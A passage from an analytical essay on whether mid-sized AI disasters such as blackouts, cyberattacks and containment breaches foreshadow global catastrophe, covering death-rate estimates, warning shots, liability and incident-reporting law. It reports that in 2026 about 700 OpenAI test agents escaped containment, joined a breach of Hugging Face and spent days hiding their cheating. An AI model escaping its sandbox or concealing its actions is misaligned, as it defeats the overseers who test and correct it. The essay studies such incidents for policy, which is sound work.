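How AI would affect blackouts depends on which explanation is right. If Nesti and colleagues are right, an AI system that caused more faults would make blackouts of every size more frequent but leave α about the same. If grids tend towards their limits, AI that helped companies run them with less spare capacity could lower α, making the largest blackouts a bigger share of all blackouts.

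### Why deaths need not follow the same curve

The number of deaths in a blackout depends on how many people lose power, how long they are without it, and how much their death rate rises. The power law describes only how many people or how much power is affected, which is limited because a blackout can't spread beyond connected grids. Nesti and colleagues note that very long blackouts are much rarer than a similar power law for duration would imply.

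The Texas blackout suggests that a short blackout could kill far fewer than a million people even if it covered the whole United States and Canada. More than two-thirds of Texans, or about 20 million people, lost power for an average of 42 hours, according to a University of Houston study cited by BuzzFeed News. About 700 deaths among them is 35 per million. At that rate, if all 380 million people in the United States and Canada lost power under the same conditions, about 13,000 would die. FERC and NERC put the number of Texans who lost power much lower, at more than 4.5 million, perhaps because their figure counts households rather than people. Using their figure would raise the estimate to about 60,000 deaths.

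This calculation assumes that deaths rise in proportion to the number of people affected. They could rise faster, since a larger blackout leaves fewer unaffected places that can send generators, fuel and ambulances. During the Texas freeze, cities that would normally have helped one another were all in trouble at once. If deaths rose with the square of the number of people affected, the exponent for deaths would be half the exponent for people affected, so the curve for deaths would be flatter until it reached its ceiling.

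### What a million deaths would take

In a rich country, about nine people in every thousand die each year. If a blackout raises that rate by a fraction r, the number of added deaths is

people affected × years without power × 0.009 × r

Setting this to a million shows how large and how long the blackout would have to be.

| Increase in the death rate | Based on | People without power for a month | People without power for a year |
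|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Spain, 2025 | 27 billion | 2.2 billion |
| 22% | Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 6.1 billion | 510 million |
| 28% | New York City, 2003 | 4.8 billion | 400 million |
| 80% | Texas, 2021 | 1.7 billion | 140 million |
| 900% | No recorded blackout | 150 million | 12 million |

*The Texas row assigns all 702 excess deaths to 20 million people who were without power for 42 hours.*

The Puerto Rico row is the most useful, because large parts of the island went without power for months after Hurricane Maria. A study commissioned by the governor estimated 2,975 excess deaths over about six months, in a population of about 3.3 million. Some of those people died in the storm itself or from other damage, so the blackout alone probably caused fewer deaths.

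At the death rates in the Puerto Rico or New York blackouts, a month-long blackout would therefore have to affect most of the world to kill a million people, and a year-long one would have to affect more people than live in the United States. At the Texas rate, a year-long blackout would have to affect 140 million people, or less than a quarter as many if only 4.5 million Texans actually lost power. But the Texas blackout was unusually deadly because it happened during a freeze, and a freeze would not last a year.

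Added deaths may not accumulate steadily, either. In Spain, the rise over three days was no longer clear over the full week, perhaps because some very frail people died only a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found that, after Hurricane Irma, residents of Florida nursing homes that lost power had about 25% higher mortality within a week but only about 10% higher within 30 days. Even so, 10% of 30 days' deaths is more than 25% of seven days' deaths, so added deaths seem to have continued after the first week.

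A blackout in one country could realistically kill a million people only if the death rate rose much faster. That could happen if water treatment and food deliveries stopped for weeks. At ten times the normal death rate, a month-long blackout affecting 150 million people would be enough. No modern blackout has come close to those conditions, so the bottom row of the table shows what would be required but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

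Killing a tenth of humanity would take a far worse failure. If all 8.3 billion people lost power for a year and their death rate rose as it did in Texas, about 60 million would die, or about 270 million if the lower count of Texans affected is correct. Killing 830 million in a year would require a worldwide death rate about 12 times the normal one.

### The claim that 90% of Americans could die

Some people believe that a long blackout could be that deadly. The best-known version of the claim comes from William Graham, chairman of the EMP Commission, which the US Congress set up to study electromagnetic pulses. A nuclear explosion high above a country could produce such a pulse and damage electrical equipment over a huge area. At a congressional hearing in 2008, Representative Roscoe Bartlett described a novel in which about 90% of Americans die within a year of an attack, and asked whether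 this was realistic. Graham replied that it was in the correct range, because the country could support about 30 million people, a tenth of its population, as a basically rural economy.

In Graham's scenario, more than 300 million people in the United States would die within a year, about 100 times the normal number. If the entire country had Puerto Rico's excess death rate after Hurricane Maria for a year, about 700,000 people would die.

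Puerto Rico is an optimistic comparison, however, because the mainland sent food, fuel and repair crews. Nobody could supply the whole United States on the same scale, so famine may be a better guide to a national blackout. The Irish famine of the 1840s killed about one person in eight. The same share of Americans today would be more than 40 million people, which is far short of both 90% of the population and the 830 million deaths that define a global catastrophe.

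Graham's comparison with a rural economy is also weak. In 1900, when few homes had electricity, the United States had about 76 million people, more than twice his number of survivors. People then had horses, hand pumps and nearby farms, which most Americans now lack, but modern survivors would have vehicles, stored grain and some fuel. A year is also long enough to ration food, move people and repair part of the grid. A 90% death toll requires nearly all of those efforts to fail.

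Other critics dispute that a pulse would cause a year-long blackout. In 2019 the Electric Power Research Institute, which electricity companies fund, concluded that one high-altitude explosion could black out several states but would probably not destroy enough large transformers to keep the whole country without power for months. Supporters of the commission answered that the institute had assumed too weak a pulse.

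That dispute is about nuclear weapons and does not settle what an AI-assisted cyberattack could do. The important question for AI is whether attackers could keep the power off for most of a year despite engineers' efforts to restore it.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

So far, engineers have restored power quickly after cyberattacks. In December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and staff restored it within about six hours by operating switches by hand. To cause a much longer blackout, attackers would have to destroy equipment that takes months to replace, or keep attacking faster than engineers could make repairs.

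AI seems most likely to help with repeated attacks. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

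Some official figures show the increase. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

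These figures count attacks, not people harmed, and no government has publicly attributed a death to the autumn campaigns. The absence of attributed deaths is only weak reassurance, because deaths from cyberattacks can take a long time to become known. In June 2024, criminals attacked a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals. A hospital trust confirmed only a year later that a delayed test result had contributed to a patient's death.

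Hospitals provide the clearest evidence that cyberattacks kill people. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) estimated that ransomware attacks on US hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. A hundred times as many attacks, each equally harmful, would kill about 1,000 of these patients a year. To kill a million people, attackers would need a different kind of attack, such as shutting off water or power to a large population for months.

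## Whether a mid-sized disaster makes a larger one less likely

The calculations so far mostly treat AI disasters as independent, meaning that one does not change the chance of the next. But people respond to disasters. A warning event, often called a warning shot, is a harmful but limited event that could lead people to act against larger ones.

A mid-sized disaster would also be evidence that the risk is higher than people thought. In the earlier single-curve example, the chance of a global catastrophe in the following decade was 2.0% after ten years without a mid-sized disaster and 4.1% after ten years with one. New rules would have to cut the risk by about half just to bring it back to 2.0%. So even if a disaster led to good rules, forecasters could still estimate a higher risk than they would have after a decade without one.

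### Why a warning event might protect people

Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel doubted that an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, because they expected warning events to lead to protective rules first. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that pauses and mandatory oversight look politically infeasible while the danger seems abstract, but that a visible failure could open them to discussion.

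People disagree a lot about how well society would respond. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) lists this among the main differences between its concerned and skeptical participants. The skeptics rarely found theoretical arguments persuasive, but said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. Even so, learning the answer to one of the best test questions the participants could find for the years to 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, on average.

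Governments may not need a disaster at all. The panel's median expert gave an even chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts' other answers imply only about a 16% chance of an AI disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031, so many of them must expect governments to act before one happens. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. (This did not count as a restricted release, because the models were already out.)

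*Warning shots*, a 2026 forum post, argues that politicians have an unusually strong reason to act early on AI, because the first disaster could kill them too. It compares AI to nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had detonated one. However, the governments that understood nuclear weapons best later built tens of thousands of them.

How much warning events can protect against a global catastrophe depends on how often a smaller disaster comes before one. Suppose each mid-sized disaster has a fixed chance of leading to rules that prevent every later global catastrophe, and disasters continue until either those rules are in place or a global catastrophe happens.

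| Share of million-death disasters that are global catastrophes | Chance that a global catastrophe comes first, if 10% of mid-sized disasters lead to such rules | The same, if 50% do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (α = 1) | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 1.8% (α = 0.6) | 15% | 3.5% |
| 26% (α = 0.2) | 78% | 41% |
| 33% (the earlier mixture with AI takeover) | 83% | 50% |

Warning events are most useful when the curve is steep, but even then they could be a terrible way to learn. With α = 0.6 and a 10% chance that each disaster leads to rules, it would take about nine disasters of at least a million deaths, on average, to produce either rules or a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The last row is also optimistic, because it assumes that rules made after an ordinary disaster would prevent a takeover.

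### How a disaster can lead to a worse one

Samotsvety called its forecasts of million-death events "potential precursors of existential risk", but did not explain how one would lead to the other. The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023) describes hazards that escalate into global catastrophes when societies are vulnerable to them. A mid-sized disaster can create that vulnerability by using up hospital capacity, public money or trust in government. The First World War killed about 20 million people. Its troop movements helped to spread the 1918 influenza, and the grievances it left contributed to the Second World War, which killed about three times as many people as the first.

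A disaster can both lower and raise the risk of a larger one. Samotsvety's notes on pandemics point out that people learned from COVID-19, but also that many might refuse restrictions next time. The notes also mention that humanity survived a huge volcanic eruption in 536 that came soon before the Plague of Justinian. That is some evidence against a chain of disasters ending in extinction, but much weaker evidence against one ending in a global catastrophe, since the plague killed about 15% of humanity by Steinhardt's estimate.

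A warning event could also speed up the race to build AI. The Soviet satellite Sputnik hurt nobody in 1957, but *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* describes it as the warning shot that started the space race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with game theory. In its model, two rivals choose between deploying powerful AI first and following the other. If a disaster would do the same harm D to both rivals whoever moved first, a larger D makes leading and following worse by equal amounts, so it doesn't change which one they prefer.

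The result is worse if each rival thinks its own AI is safer. If a developer thinks its own system has a 10% chance of causing the disaster and its rival's has a 20% chance, then by its estimates, deploying first reduces the expected loss by 0.1 × D, where D is the loss if the disaster happens. A warning event that makes D look larger therefore increases the incentive to rush.

However, somebody deploys the AI whether a rival leads or follows. A larger D would still make both sides keener on an enforceable agreement not to deploy. The paper accepts that a warning event could change the race if it were severe enough to lead to outside liability or rules for sharing the winner's profits.

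Even without a race, people might draw the wrong lesson. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists conditions for a useful warning, including that the event must come early enough, surprise people, look like the work of AI, and turn them against further AI development. An AI-assisted pandemic could easily fail to meet the last two conditions. Researchers still dispute where COVID-19 came from, and proving that a chatbot had helped someone make a virus would be even harder. People would also want AI to help design the vaccine, and governments might be too busy with the sick to regulate AI companies that were still working normally.

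In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI companies to respond to a bioweapon attack by blaming the attacker and asking to build better defences faster. But they also note that after the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a small AI disaster in the same way. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* likewise warns safety advocates not to rely on a disaster to persuade people.

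### The accident triangle

Safety engineers have argued for decades about whether small accidents are a guide to large ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that out of 330 similar workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. His original records are lost, so nobody can check the ratio. Many managers concluded from it that small and large accidents have the same causes, so preventing the small ones would prevent the large ones too. Their conclusion is close to the single-curve view of AI disasters.

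Two disasters at BP operations are the best-known evidence against the managers' conclusion. In March 2005, workers at the company's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, causing an explosion that killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery's low injury rate had made it look safer than it was. Most of the injuries included in such rates are falls, cuts and strains, and preventing those doesn't stop a tower from overfilling.

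In April 2010 a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 people. Managers from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work for a day.

Both sites had received better warnings. Before the Texas City explosion, eight serious releases of flammable material had come from the same vent stack. Six weeks before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, oil or gas had entered the same well, and the crew took about half an hour to notice.

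Small events are still evidence about large ones when they share a cause, but the amount of harm they do is a poor guide to whether they share it. For someone worried about AI takeover, an AI system that escapes from a test and hurts nobody is more informative than a fatal self-driving car crash, much as a release from the vent stack was more informative than a fall at the refinery.

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to be the second kind of event. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony from Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that about 700 of the 10,000 agents in OpenAI's test took part in the breach and that agents spent days trying to hide their cheating. People who fear an AI takeover worry about this combination of coordination and concealment.

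But the agents were trying to do well on a test, not to seize power. Higgins (2026) argues in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI had not restricted them properly and that they followed a logical path to an outside server. On that reading, the incident is mostly evidence of careless testing. Bad containment and hidden aims could both contribute to a takeover, but they need different remedies.

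### Punitive damages for smaller harms

Some policies work only if small and large disasters are linked. The clearest example is in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil. Courts normally make a company pay for the harm it causes. But as Weil explains in the magazine Noema, an AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt its maker and exhaust any plausible insurance. The company would pay nothing more for additional deaths, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to prevent them.

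Weil calls such risks uninsurable. He proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm linked to an uninsurable risk, the court should add punitive damages for the disaster that could have happened. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for the amount developers expect to pay to be about equal to the harm they expect to cause.

In a hypothetical example, releasing a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per death, the expected harm is $1 billion. If the release also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller harm of the same kind, punitive damages of $10 billion for that harm would make the developer's expected cost $1 billion too. But if the smaller harm has only a 1 in 1,000 chance, the damages would have to be $1 trillion, which no company could pay, and if there is no smaller harm, nobody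 can sue for damages.

Weil accepts this limit in a post for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), where he says liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning events. Liability also can't make the leading developer pay for harm that its rivals cause by rushing to catch up with it.

Developers might also prevent the smaller harms without making a catastrophe less likely. In a comment on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil responds that the damages should depend largely on how closely the smaller harm and the larger risk are linked. A developer would pay more if the precautions that prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk, and would pay none of these damages if the causes were completely separate. The proposal could therefore be useful against misuse and infrastructure failures, but would do little about an AI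 system that behaves well until it can take over.

By February 2026, Weil was proposing to combine punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance (Harvard College, 2026). Strict liability applies even to careful developers, and the required insurance would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. Compulsory insurance has the advantage of applying before anyone is hurt, but insurers would have to price it without data on extreme losses.

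### Laws that begin at 50 deaths

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) covers the risk that an advanced model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This low threshold is acceptable for planning rules, because a duty to consider disasters that kill more than 50 people also covers those that kill 830 million. But a developer could put most of its effort into the likelier events just above the threshold, such as expensive cyberattacks, which may have little in common with an AI takeover.

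The rules for reporting incidents are a bigger problem. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines laws in California, New York and Illinois that share a definition of a reportable incident. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is hard to establish without the information a report would contain.

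They concluded that the Hugging Face breach arguably fell outside all four, and Mission Local reports that California said the breach did not meet the threshold. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily and also informed the European Union's AI regulators, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

If the largest AI disasters have a separate cause, a law that requires reports only after harm will mostly produce reports of the wrong incidents. At Texas City, such a law would have covered the falls but could have missed the releases from the vent stack. Arnold and Llerena recommend requiring reports of whatever would most change people's understanding of the risk, including unexpected abilities and security failures that hurt nobody. These reports would be useful whether or not small and large disasters lie on one curve, but they could not reveal a dangerous system that had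 done nothing suspicious.

### Reactions to COVID-19 and Chernobyl

COVID-19 was a mid-sized disaster. Scientists produced vaccines within a year, and in May 2025 members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement. But they left the rules for sharing pathogens and vaccines to later talks, and the United States, which was leaving the organization, did not take part. That August the US government cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the first type that had been ready against COVID-19.

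*Warning shots for AI existential risk* adds that governments have done surprisingly little about protective equipment, wastewater monitoring or cleaner indoor air. COVID-19 also didn't end research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though a laboratory accident was one possible explanation for the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 that such research continued largely unrestricted around the world, and suggested that political conflict since the pandemic may have made the problem harder to solve.

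The Chernobyl explosion in 1986 killed far fewer people but led to a more effective response. Within five months, governments agreed on two treaties, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them. Soviet engineers modified the other reactors of the same type, and in 1989 nuclear operators founded an association to inspect one another's plants. No reactor of that type has had a comparable accident since.

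One reason for the success is that engineers could identify what had gone wrong. Tests at another Soviet plant in 1983 had already revealed a dangerous flaw in the control rods, but the authorities did not correct it until after the explosion. The repairs were specific to that design, so they could not protect the Japanese reactors at Fukushima, where a tsunami knocked out the power for cooling in 2011 and caused the only other accident with the highest international severity rating.

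AI developers may find it harder to learn from an accident in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast them with NASA, whose engineers traced the fatal Apollo 1 fire to its probable causes and corrected the spacecraft. They say that when an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without finding the cause.

### Reactions to AI incidents in 2026

The Hugging Face breach quickly drew political attention even though it killed nobody. Two days after OpenAI accepted responsibility, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026) reported that the White House was following the case. On the same day, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In September, senators from both parties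 demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said of the recent incidents, "These are our warning shots." Paul Ohm, a law professor, urged senators to consider strict liability when AI agents kill people or damage critical infrastructure. But two senators, one from each party, worried that slowing down would help China, much as the game theory predicts. A third senator, Ruben Gallego, doubted that a government as controlling as China's would let rogue AI agents operate unchecked.

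These responses are good evidence that an incident can get politicians' attention without killing anyone. They are much weaker evidence that such an incident will make a catastrophe less likely, because a bill, a hearing and a request for information do not change how anyone builds or tests AI.

Companies' responses were also mixed. OpenAI said it needed better alignment, stronger protections during tests and closer monitoring, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. But experts interviewed for Tredger's (2026) *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros* said the breach had not reduced businesses' enthusiasm for AI agents. KQED also cites the Future of Life Institute's finding that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models came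 close to certain danger levels.

LawAI notes that Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute also disclosed serious containment failures in 2026. At the hearing, Senator Andy Kim warned that many more incidents may never become public. If disclosures become rarer, outsiders will have trouble telling whether developers have fixed the problem or stopped reporting it.
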